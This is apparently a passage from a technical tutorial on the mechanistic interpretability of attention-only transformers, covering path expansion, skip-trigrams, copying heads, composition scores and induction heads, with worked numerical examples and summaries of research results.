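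A head's W_O is a block of rows of the large matrix in the row convention and a block of columns in the column convention. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions and d_model = 768, the large matrix is square, so a program that takes 64 columns from a matrix stored for row vectors gets a block of the expected shape but with the wrong numbers. TransformerLens avoids this problem by storing the weights with a separate axis for heads. It also returns the OV product as a pair of factors, without multiplying them.

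A definition used in proofs has to be complete. Phuong and Hutter complain that many deep-learning papers describe their models only informally. Their own pseudocode for a GPT-style model, including training and text generation, takes fewer than 50 lines and states every input, output and shape. They use different letters for the destination and source sequences, which helps show why their mask is correct. Their informal introduction is less precise. It says the query comes from the token "currently being predicted", but their algorithm computes it from the current token, and a causal model uses the output to predict the next token.

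Huben and Morris define a head in one line by treating W_QK, W_OV and the mask as its parameters, which they can then choose directly in a proof. But their definition lets W_QK and W_OV be any d_model by d_model matrices, of any rank. When d_model = 768, one of their heads can therefore multiply every vector by an arbitrary 768 by 768 matrix. Doing the same with d_head = 64 would take up to 12 heads.

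The notation of Elhage and colleagues leaves out details that a program needs, but it makes routes through a model easy to read. We read W_U W_O W_V W_E from right to left, following a token through the embedding, the value, the head's output and the logits. The same route in the row convention is W_E W_V W_O W_U, which we read from left to right. Franco and colleagues label the two positions d and s, for destination and source, so the indices show which way information moves.

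### A checklist for an unfamiliar definition

1. Multiply a single token's vector by W_Q using the printed shapes. If W_Q has d_model columns, the vectors are columns and the OV matrix is W_O W_V. If it has d_model rows, the vectors are rows and the OV matrix is W_V W_O.
2. Find the index over which the softmax sums. It belongs to the source, and the other index belongs to the destination.
3. Apply the mask to the first token, which should have only itself as a source. In a head without a limited window, the last token should have every token as a source.
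4. Look for √d_head in the scores, in the softmax and inside W_QK. It should appear exactly once.
5. Check whether each subscript or superscript refers to a position, a layer, a head or an entry of a vector.
6. Test any code with different values for the text length, d_model, d_head and the vocabulary size, so that a misplaced transpose causes an error. The three-token example works for a single head, because its text length is 3, its d_model is 2 and its d_head is 1. The output at position 3 should be (−2/7, −1/7).

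## Stacking heads into an attention-only decoder

An attention-only transformer combines its heads by addition. Each layer adds the outputs of its heads to the vectors it received, and after the last layer the model turns the vector at each position into logits. For L layers of H heads, the definition is

x_i^(0) = W_E t_i

x_i^(ℓ) = x_i^(ℓ−1) + Σ_h Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij^(ℓ,h) W_OV^(ℓ,h) x_j^(ℓ−1)  for ℓ = 1, …, L

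logits at position i = W_U x_i^(L)

The superscript (ℓ,h) marks head h in layer ℓ. Each head computes an attention pattern from x^(ℓ−1) using its own W_QK. All heads in a layer take the same vectors as input, so a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers but not of other heads in the same layer. The definition omits biases and layer normalisation, which most trained models have.

Models differ in where they add position information. Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, so positions affect the attention scores but never enter the running sum. Adhikari adds them to the token embeddings, so every later matrix receives them.

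### The residual stream

The running sum x_i^(ℓ) is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later head adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found some heads that attend mainly to the present token and have a W_OV with large negative eigenvalues, and they suggest that these heads may clear information that is no longer needed.

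Like queries and keys, the residual stream has no preferred axes. If we multiply W_E and every W_O on the left by any rotation R of the d_model-dimensional space, and multiply W_U and every W_Q, W_K and W_V on the right by Rᵀ, every vector in the stream rotates but the scores and logits stay the same. A single entry of x_i therefore has no meaning of its own, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

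### Joining the heads or adding them

Vaswani and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, multiply the joined results of all heads by one large output matrix. To see that this equals the sum of separate heads, cut the large matrix into blocks of d_head columns, one block per head. Block multiplication then gives

[W_O^1 W_O^2 … W_O^H] · (r^1, r^2, …, r^H) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^H r^H

where the round brackets stand for the result vectors stacked in a column.

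We can check this by adding a second head to the three-token example. Let its W_Q be [0, 0], so that all its scores are zero and position 3 gives each source a weight of 1/3. Let W_V be [0, 1] and W_O be (1, 3)ᵀ. The values are 0, 1 and 1, the result at position 3 is 2/3, and the output is (2/3, 2). The first head's output there was (−2/7, −1/7), so the two add up to (8/21, 13/7). In the joined form, the large output matrix has the two heads' W_O as its columns:

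[[2, 1], [1, 3]] · (−1/7, 2/3) = (8/21, 13/7)

The model adds this to x_3 = (1, 1), which gives (29/21, 20/7).

In this identity, each head's contribution to the residual stream is a separate term in a sum, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

### Counting the parameters

For a model with two layers of 12 heads, a d_model of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the counts are as follows.

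| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | 768 × 50,000 | 38,400,000 |
| First attention layer | 12 × 196,608 | 2,359,296 |
| Second attention layer | 12 × 196,608 | 2,359,296 |
| Unembedding W_U | 50,000 × 768 | 38,400,000 |
| Total | | 81,518,592 |

Attention uses about 4.7 million parameters, 6% of the total. The other 77 million are in the two matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. Researchers still train models of this kind to study them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, analyses one with two layers of eight heads and about 3 million parameters.

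### Path expansion

A model with no layers computes W_U W_E t_i, so it predicts the next token from the present token alone. Adding one layer and substituting its output into the formula for the logits gives

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij^h W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path, which is the whole zero-layer model. Each head contributes one further term, which follows a source token through the embedding, the head and the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion. In their tensor notation, it multiplies out a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route:

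(Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E) = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The three-token example becomes a complete one-layer model if we give it a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c. Let their embeddings be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let the rows of W_U be the same three vectors. With only the original head, the text "a b c" produces these logits at position 3:

| Route | Logit of a | Logit of b | Logit of c |
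|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Head, source a (weight 1/7) | 2/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Head, source b (weight 2/7) | −4/7 | −2/7 | −6/7 |
| Head, source c (weight 4/7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5/7 | 6/7 | 11/7 |

Running the model in the ordinary way gives the same totals. The head's output changes x_3 from (1, 1) to (5/7, 6/7), and multiplying by W_U gives 5/7, 6/7 and 11/7.

Each layer adds a factor to the product. A route either skips the layer or passes through one of its H heads, so there are 1 + H choices per layer and (1 + H)^L routes through L layers. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 routes: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) derives the same decomposition and counts the routes by length. The number that pass through exactly l heads is the binomial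 coefficient "L choose l" times H^l.

The expansion is exact when we hold the attention patterns fixed. In a two-layer model, the second layer's patterns depend on the first layer's output, and the 169 terms don't show that dependence.

The number of routes grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the first GPT without its MLP layers, has about 23 trillion. Only 9,649 of these pass through two heads or fewer, but these short routes may matter far out of proportion to their number. Dong and colleagues studied networks in which each layer's output replaces its input, so every route passes through a head in every layer. For attention without a mask, and with small enough weights and inputs, they proved that the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector at a doubly exponential rate as layers are added. Adding the input back in each layer restores the short routes,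 including the direct path, which keeps different tokens distinct. They concluded that deep attention networks behave like a collection of shallow ones.

### Reading a one-layer model as skip-trigrams

For each head in a one-layer model, we can multiply the embedding and unembedding into the two matrices from the earlier sections:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E / √d_head  and  W_U W_OV W_E

Both are tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The first gives the score between any destination token and any source token, ignoring position. The second gives the change in every logit when the head attends fully to a given source token.

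One entry from each table together describe a pattern of three tokens: a source somewhere earlier in the text, the current token as the destination, and a next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C". They describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model, from the direct path, and several skip-trigram models, from the heads.

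The large entries include many recognisable patterns. In one, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Other patterns depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Some heads partly specialise in words such as "Ralph", which the tokenizer splits in two when there is no leading space. After "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely. A few heads depend mainly on position, such as one that attends to the present or previous token almost regardless of what those tokens are.

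A one-layer model with 12 heads has 25 of these tables, one for the direct path and two for each head. Together they hold 62.5 billion entries, all computed from about 79 million parameters. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a model in this form to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The tables leave none of the algorithm hidden, but they have too many entries for anyone to hold in mind.

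A head's table may have an entry near zero for a useful pattern because another head already covers that pattern, so one head's table alone doesn't show whether the model has learned it.

### Why some errors are unavoidable

A head stores its skip-trigrams as products. Its contribution depends on the source and the destination through the attention weight, and on the source and the next token through the OV table, but no number depends on all three tokens at once. The earlier "keep … in mind" example shows the consequence. Write w_in and w_at for the weights that "in" and "at" give to "keep", and m and b for the amounts that "keep" adds to "mind" and "bay":

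| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | w_in m | w_in b |
| at | w_at m | w_at b |

The correct phrases, "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", are on one diagonal, and the errors are on the other. Both diagonals have the same product, w_in w_at m b. Attention weights are positive, so if the head raises both correct phrases, m and b are positive and the head also raises both errors.

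Two heads can avoid the problem. One attends from "in" to "keep" and promotes only "mind", while the other attends from "at" to "keep" and promotes only "bay". But this takes one head per phrase, and a model has far fewer heads than phrases. The direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared.

Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs, but they did not measure how much they reduce the model's accuracy. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the errors to attention comparing tokens in pairs, and proposes an attention mechanism with an added term for three-way interactions.

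### Sources compete for attention

The skip-trigram reading is exact only for a given attention pattern. The QK table contains scores, and the softmax turns each score into a weight by dividing its exponential by the sum of the exponentials in the row. Suppose that when the head attends from "in", the exponential for "keep" is 8 and those for the rest of the text sum to 2. "Keep" then has a weight of 0.8, and if full attention to it would add 3 to the logit of "mind", the head adds 2.4. Adding a word with an exponential of 30 and a column of zeros in the OV table lowers the weight on "keep" to 8/40, so the head adds only 0.6. The added word suppresses "mind" through the softmax alone.

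A one-layer model can therefore compute things that no fixed list of skip-trigrams can, since one earlier token can switch off the effect of another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the attention pattern depends on all the available source tokens, but their examples treat each skip-trigram separately.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence of how much this matters in a trained model. It studies GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers, but whose first attention layer reads the token embeddings directly, as a one-layer model does. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features, and tries to predict from rules when a feature of a head's output is active. In a typical first-layer rule, a feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared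 earlier.

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features for each head and tested the rules on the texts that activated each feature most strongly and on randomly chosen texts that did not activate it. About 100 skip-gram rules described most of the features well, though they did worse in higher layers. But over a quarter of the features, even in the first layer, also involved what they call absence rules, in which a distracting token draws more attention than the expected source and lowers the feature's activation. Inspecting the texts that activate a feature rarely reveals such a rule, because the distractor tends to be missing from them. Skip-trigrams therefore seem to describe early heads fairly well but incompletely.

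### How many heads copy

Most of the heads in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined appear to copy. The OV table raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and the QK table directs attention to tokens that could come next. A name that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again, but only where a name would fit. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a primitive form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to earlier text in its context.

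To count copying heads, the researchers looked at the eigenvalues of the OV table, W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens whose logits the head changes in the same proportions. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits. The combination might be all the plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables.

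The test has a weakness that our three-token vocabulary illustrates. The OV table in that example is

| Attended token | Added to a | Added to b | Added to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 1, so the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes is also 1, the highest possible value. Yet attending to b lowers the logit of b, and attending to a raises the logit of c more than that of a. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 2 − 1 + 0, so a positive total means only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

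Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying rather than proof. They also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. These measures agreed in their models, but none is a definitive definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps predict pronouns and verb forms without repeating any token.

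### A task that one head cannot solve

Adhikari trained very small attention-only models on a simplified version of indirect object identification. In the original task, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Adhikari reduced each prompt to a start marker, three names and an end marker. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary. Six names give only 60 possible sequences.

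A model with no layers gave each of the six names a probability of about 1/6. With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 0.5. With one layer and two heads, it answered every sequence correctly. The two-head model had no more parameters than the one-head model, because each of its heads had half as many dimensions.

A single head fails because its attention weights would have to meet contradictory conditions. Suppose the head gives fixed weights a₂, a₃ and a₄ to the three name positions and raises each name's logit in proportion to the total weight on that name. Answering "John Mary Mary" correctly requires a₂ > a₃ + a₄, and answering "John Mary John" correctly requires a₃ > a₂ + a₄. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2a₄, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative. A head that lowers the logits of the names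 it attends to also fails, because the four names missing from the sequence would then score highest.

A second head solves the problem. Suppose the first head gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two names and adds 1 to both logits, while the second attends only to the third name and subtracts 1 from its logit. The name that appears once then ends with 1, and every other name ends with 0. Adhikari found a similar but not identical arrangement in the trained model. At the end marker, the first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's mostly along their difference, the correct name minus the incorrect name.

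Adhikari presents the task as beyond the capacity of skip-trigram models, which is right if the skip-trigrams ignore position. Each appearance of a name would then change that name's logit by the same amount, so the logit of a name that appears once would fall between those of a name that appears twice and a name that doesn't appear, and could never be the highest. But the two-head solution above uses only skip-trigrams that specify the source's position, such as "this name in third place … end marker, lower this name". Its success therefore shows only that this task needs position, or competition between sources, in addition to skip-trigrams, not that one-layer models in general need more than skip-trigrams.

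When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%. On average across the sequences, both heads still attended most to the correct name, which Adhikari took as a sign that they could use relationships between the names instead of positions. But in a one-layer model without position embeddings, a name's score at the end marker depends only on the name itself, so repeating the name doesn't change its score.

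The average attention can favour the correct name even when the head has not detected any repetition. Suppose the exponentiated score is always 4 for John and 1 for Mary, ignoring the markers. In "John Mary Mary", the correct name gets 4/6 of the attention and each copy of the repeated name gets 1/6. In "Mary John John", the correct name gets 1/9 and each copy of the repeated name gets 4/9. On average, the correct name gets 0.39 and each copy of the repeated name gets 0.31.

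Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the model earned its perfect score on sequences it had already seen. The score shows that two heads in one layer can represent the answers and that training can find suitable weights, but not that the model learned a rule it could apply to a new pair of names. Adhikari also did not test longer or more varied sequences.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. To see how the second head used the first, he subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the query, 93 for the value and 27 for the key, so the second head depended on the first mainly through its query and value. The sizes of these drops are hard to interpret, because random guessing among six names would be right about 17% of the time. An accuracy near zero suggests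 that the subtraction gave the second head inputs unlike those in training, rather than only removing information.

### From a reading to a proved bound

Researchers who understand how a model works should be able to predict its accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea as a test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head attention-only models, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models had a d_model of 32 and an average accuracy of 99.92%.

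Path expansion gave a simple reading of these models, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, while the direct path and the position embeddings have little effect. On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 when the source number increases by one, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. For the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the head gives 53% of its attention to the 40, slightly more than to the three 39s together.

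Gross and colleagues then used different amounts of this reading to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Type of proof | What it uses | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The split into separate routes | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
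| Best sub-cubic | The whole reading of the head | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The reason comes from comparing a wrong answer's logit with the correct answer's, which should be higher. The difference between them is the direct path's contribution plus a weighted average over the four sources. Multiplying this difference by the softmax denominator, which is positive, keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term per source.

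Without position effects, the sum for the list 40, 12, 7, 30 is exactly halfway between the sums for 40, 12, 12, 30 and 40, 7, 7, 30. So if the correct answer wins in both of those lists, it also wins in the original. To account for position effects, the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

The sub-cubic proofs save more work by replacing exact calculations with worst cases. For instance, because the score depends almost entirely on the source number, they can replace the whole QK table with a rank-one approximation. The bounds were tighter for models whose table was closer to rank one, which supports using such bounds to measure how faithful an interpretation is.

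The tightness of the bound also depends on how the proof combines worst cases. If two quantities depend on the same number, bounding them separately can use a different value of that number for each. One remedy is to move the average part of the second quantity into the first before bounding either. Without this step, the best sub-cubic bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Some of the gap between the bounds and the true accuracy comes from small errors that the reading doesn't explain. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel in the trained model. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case error in the scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about the OV table, and report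 that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

These proofs also took a lot of manual work, because researchers had to write one for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the vectors in many layers with one shared set of features. For a small language model, the method gave informative bounds within single MLP layers, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

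## How heads in different layers combine

A head in the second layer takes as input the token embeddings plus the first layer's output. It multiplies that sum by W_Q, W_K and W_V, so the first layer's output can affect its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Without composition, a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

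### Query, key and value composition

Take one head in each layer, and write y_i for the first-layer head's output at position i:

y_i = Σ_{m ≤ i} A⁽¹⁾_im W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_m

The second-layer head receives x_i + y_i. Its score for a destination i and a source j is therefore

s_ij = (x_i + y_i)ᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ (x_j + y_j) / √d_head

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

| Term, before scaling | What the second-layer head compares | Composition |
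|---|---|---|
| x_iᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ x_j | The two tokens | None |
| y_iᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ x_j | What the first-layer head wrote at the destination, and the source token | Query |
| x_iᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ y_j | The destination token, and what the first-layer head wrote at the source | Key |
| y_iᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ y_j | What the first-layer head wrote at both positions | Query and key |

With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the comparison has 13 parts, so each score in the second layer is a sum of 169 terms.

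Value composition appears in the message from position j, which is W_OV⁽²⁾ x_j + W_OV⁽²⁾ y_j. Substituting the formula for y_j into the second part and adding over all sources gives

Σ_{m ≤ i} (A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾)_im W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_m

This has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention pattern A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾ and OV matrix W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but no heads that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

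In deep models, virtual heads far outnumber ordinary ones. But a virtual head has no parameters of its own, so training can change it only by changing the two heads that form it.

Query and key composition change the entries of A⁽²⁾ itself, and so determine where the second-layer head attends. Their terms enter the score before the softmax, so they don't reduce to a product of attention patterns.

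### An induction head built by hand

Key composition is enough to build an induction head. For example, after the text START A B C A, a good guess for the next token is B, since B followed A earlier. Each position has a vector of eight entries in two blocks of four. The first block holds a one-hot label for the current token, and the second is spare and starts at zero.

The first-layer head attends only to the previous position and copies the token label it finds there into the spare block. (A softmax can only approach a weight of exactly 1, but we can treat it as 1 here.) At position 1, the head can attend only to itself, so it copies START. The second-layer head compares the present token at the destination with the spare block at each source. A match scores ln 36 and anything else scores 0. At position 5, where the present token is A, the result is:

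| Source | Token | Spare block | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 1 | 1/40 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 1 | 1/40 |
| 3 | B | A | ln 36 | 36 | 36/40 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 1 | 1/40 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 1 | 1/40 |

The head gives B nine tenths of its attention because of the token before B. It copies the present-token block of each source, multiplied by 10, into the output. If the unembedding reads only the present-token block, B gets a logit of 9. A gets 1.5, including 1 from the direct path, and START and C get 0.25 each. The model therefore gives B a probability above 0.999.

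Both heads have d_head = 4. With I for the 4 by 4 identity matrix, their matrices are

W_OV⁽¹⁾ = [[0, 0], [I, 0]]  W_QK⁽²⁾ = 2 ln 36 · [[0, I], [0, 0]]  W_OV⁽²⁾ = 10 · [[I, 0], [0, 0]]

where the factor 2 in W_QK⁽²⁾ cancels the division by √d_head. For key composition, the relevant product is W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾, which is 2 ln 36 · [[I, 0], [0, 0]]. It matches each token with itself, whichever token it is, so the head can repeat sequences that never occurred in training. The corresponding products for query and value composition, W_QK⁽²⁾ᵀ W_OV⁽¹⁾ and W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾, are both zero.

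If we remove the first-layer head and let the second-layer head recompute its pattern, all of its attention scores become 0 and the weight on B falls from 36/40 to 1/5. The model then predicts A. But if we freeze the second-layer pattern before removing the first-layer head, the logits don't change. So the first-layer head affects the prediction only by changing the second-layer head's attention pattern.

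### Why the start token matters

Without START, the text is A B C A, and position 1 holds the first A. The first-layer head there can attend only to itself, so it writes A into A's own spare block. The spare block of B at position 2 also contains A. From position 4, both sources match:

| Source | Token | Spare block | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 36/74 |
| 2 | B | A | 36/74 |
| 3 | C | B | 1/74 |
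| 4 | A | C | 1/74 |

The first A ties with B. With the direct path included, A gets a logit of 6 and B gets 4.86, so the model wrongly predicts A. START prevents this error because it occupies the position where a token looks like its own predecessor, and START never occurs again, so it can't cause a false match.

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained had such a token at the start of each text, and their induction heads used it as an attention sink when the current token had not appeared before. The hand-built head has no attention sink, so when it finds no match at C in the original text, it spreads its attention evenly over all four sources.

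It also gives all earlier matches equal weight. In START A B A C A, both B and C follow an earlier A, so the last position gives each a weight of 36/76.

### A second way to build an induction head

An induction head can also use query composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the present token to previous copies of it and copies their position embedding to the present token. The induction head then uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query to attend to the next token. In START A B C A, the earlier head would copy the embedding for position 2, and the induction head would attend to B at position 3.

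This method, which the researchers call pointer arithmetic, needs position information in the residual stream. The models in both their studies lack this information there, so they have to use key composition.

### Measuring composition in a trained model

To find which heads in a trained two-layer model work together, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score for each pair of heads from the weights alone:

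| Composition | Score |
|---|---|
| Query | ‖W_QK⁽²⁾ᵀ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_QK⁽²⁾‖ ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖) |
| Key | ‖W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_QK⁽²⁾‖ ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖) |
| Value | ‖W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_OV⁽²⁾‖ ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖) |

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The score is high when the first-layer head writes in directions that the second-layer head reads. For the hand-built pair, the score is 1/2 for key composition and 0 for query and value composition.

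Two heads that use the same r directions with equal strength score 1/√r, which is 1/2 for r = 4 and 1/8 for r = 64, so even a perfect fit usually scores below 1. Unrelated heads score above zero. For random matrices with d_model = 768, the typical score is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, and found that most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

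In the original diagram, the only substantial composition was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which were induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

That diagram was wrong because of the Frobenius-norm error described earlier. For key composition, the software computed the norm of W_K⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ W_Q⁽²⁾ᵀ instead of W_Q⁽²⁾ᵀ W_K⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾. The faulty formula also requires the second-layer head's query to read the same kind of information that the first-layer head moved. An induction head meets this requirement because it compares a token with a copied token, but other kinds of composition may not.

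If the second-layer head in the hand-built example compared the spare blocks at both positions instead, its keys would still depend entirely on the first-layer head. The correct key-composition score would still be 1/2, but the faulty calculation would give 0.

In the corrected diagram, the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so they probably match on more than one preceding token.

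### Testing the explanation

A high composition score shows that one head can read another's output, but not how it uses that output. Elhage and colleagues therefore ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Word statistics don't help predict random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token in an earlier copy.

Researchers now use versions of this test to find induction heads in larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a sequence of N = 1,000 tokens once and scores each head by

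I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{i=N+1}^{2N−1} A_{i, i−N+1}

This score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after its match in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. The score depends only on where a head attends, so it doesn't measure whether the head copies the token it attends to.

The weights supported the explanation too. An induction head needs a QK term that matches a token with itself and an OV matrix that copies, and both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head in the model scored near the maximum for eigenvalue positivity on both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by their key composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. They argued that strong composition doesn't require positive eigenvalues, and that the selection didn't favour OV matrices that copy.

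They also measured how much the virtual heads contributed to the model's predictions. Virtual heads appear only when we multiply out the layers, so a program can't simply switch them off. The researchers instead ran the model several times with its original attention patterns:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it with those patterns, save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
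3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. This restores the routes through one head.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model, this also restores the virtual heads.

The change in loss between successive runs measures the marginal effect of routes of each length. Virtual heads had a small effect. Among the routes through a single head, those through second-layer heads were the ones to focus on.

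The first layer still matters in these runs because they all use the saved patterns, so the second-layer heads attend where the first layer directed them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates the first layer's effect on the second layer from its direct contribution to the output, using another two-layer model trained on an in-context learning task. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution, while leaving the second layer's patterns and values intact, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, before the induction heads had taken over, that contribution had helped reduce the loss.

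### Induction heads during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, including attention-only models with one to six layers. Because their larger models were too complicated to analyse from the weights, they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

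They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In every model with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token is, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. In the small models, the rise came after roughly 1 to 3 billion of the 10 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer model never formed them, and its in-context learning hardly improved.

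The predictions changed as we would expect if induction heads were responsible. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, since other forms of composition might have developed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could mix each key with the one before it:

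k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B comes mostly from the A before it, so one head can do what the hand-built pair does. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they did without them.

The most direct evidence came from removing individual heads from trained models. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called the evidence for these models strong and causal. They did not run these experiments on their largest models, of up to 13 billion parameters, and described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

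### How much induction heads matter in larger models

Removing induction heads also had large effects in some later experiments on bigger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models that had to learn synthetic token sequences in context. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

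Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples of a task. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on correct examples and inserted it into a prompt with shuffled answers. They then scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

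The researchers studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped, but heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score well on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore hurt few-shot learning by removing some function-vector heads too. When the researchers left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

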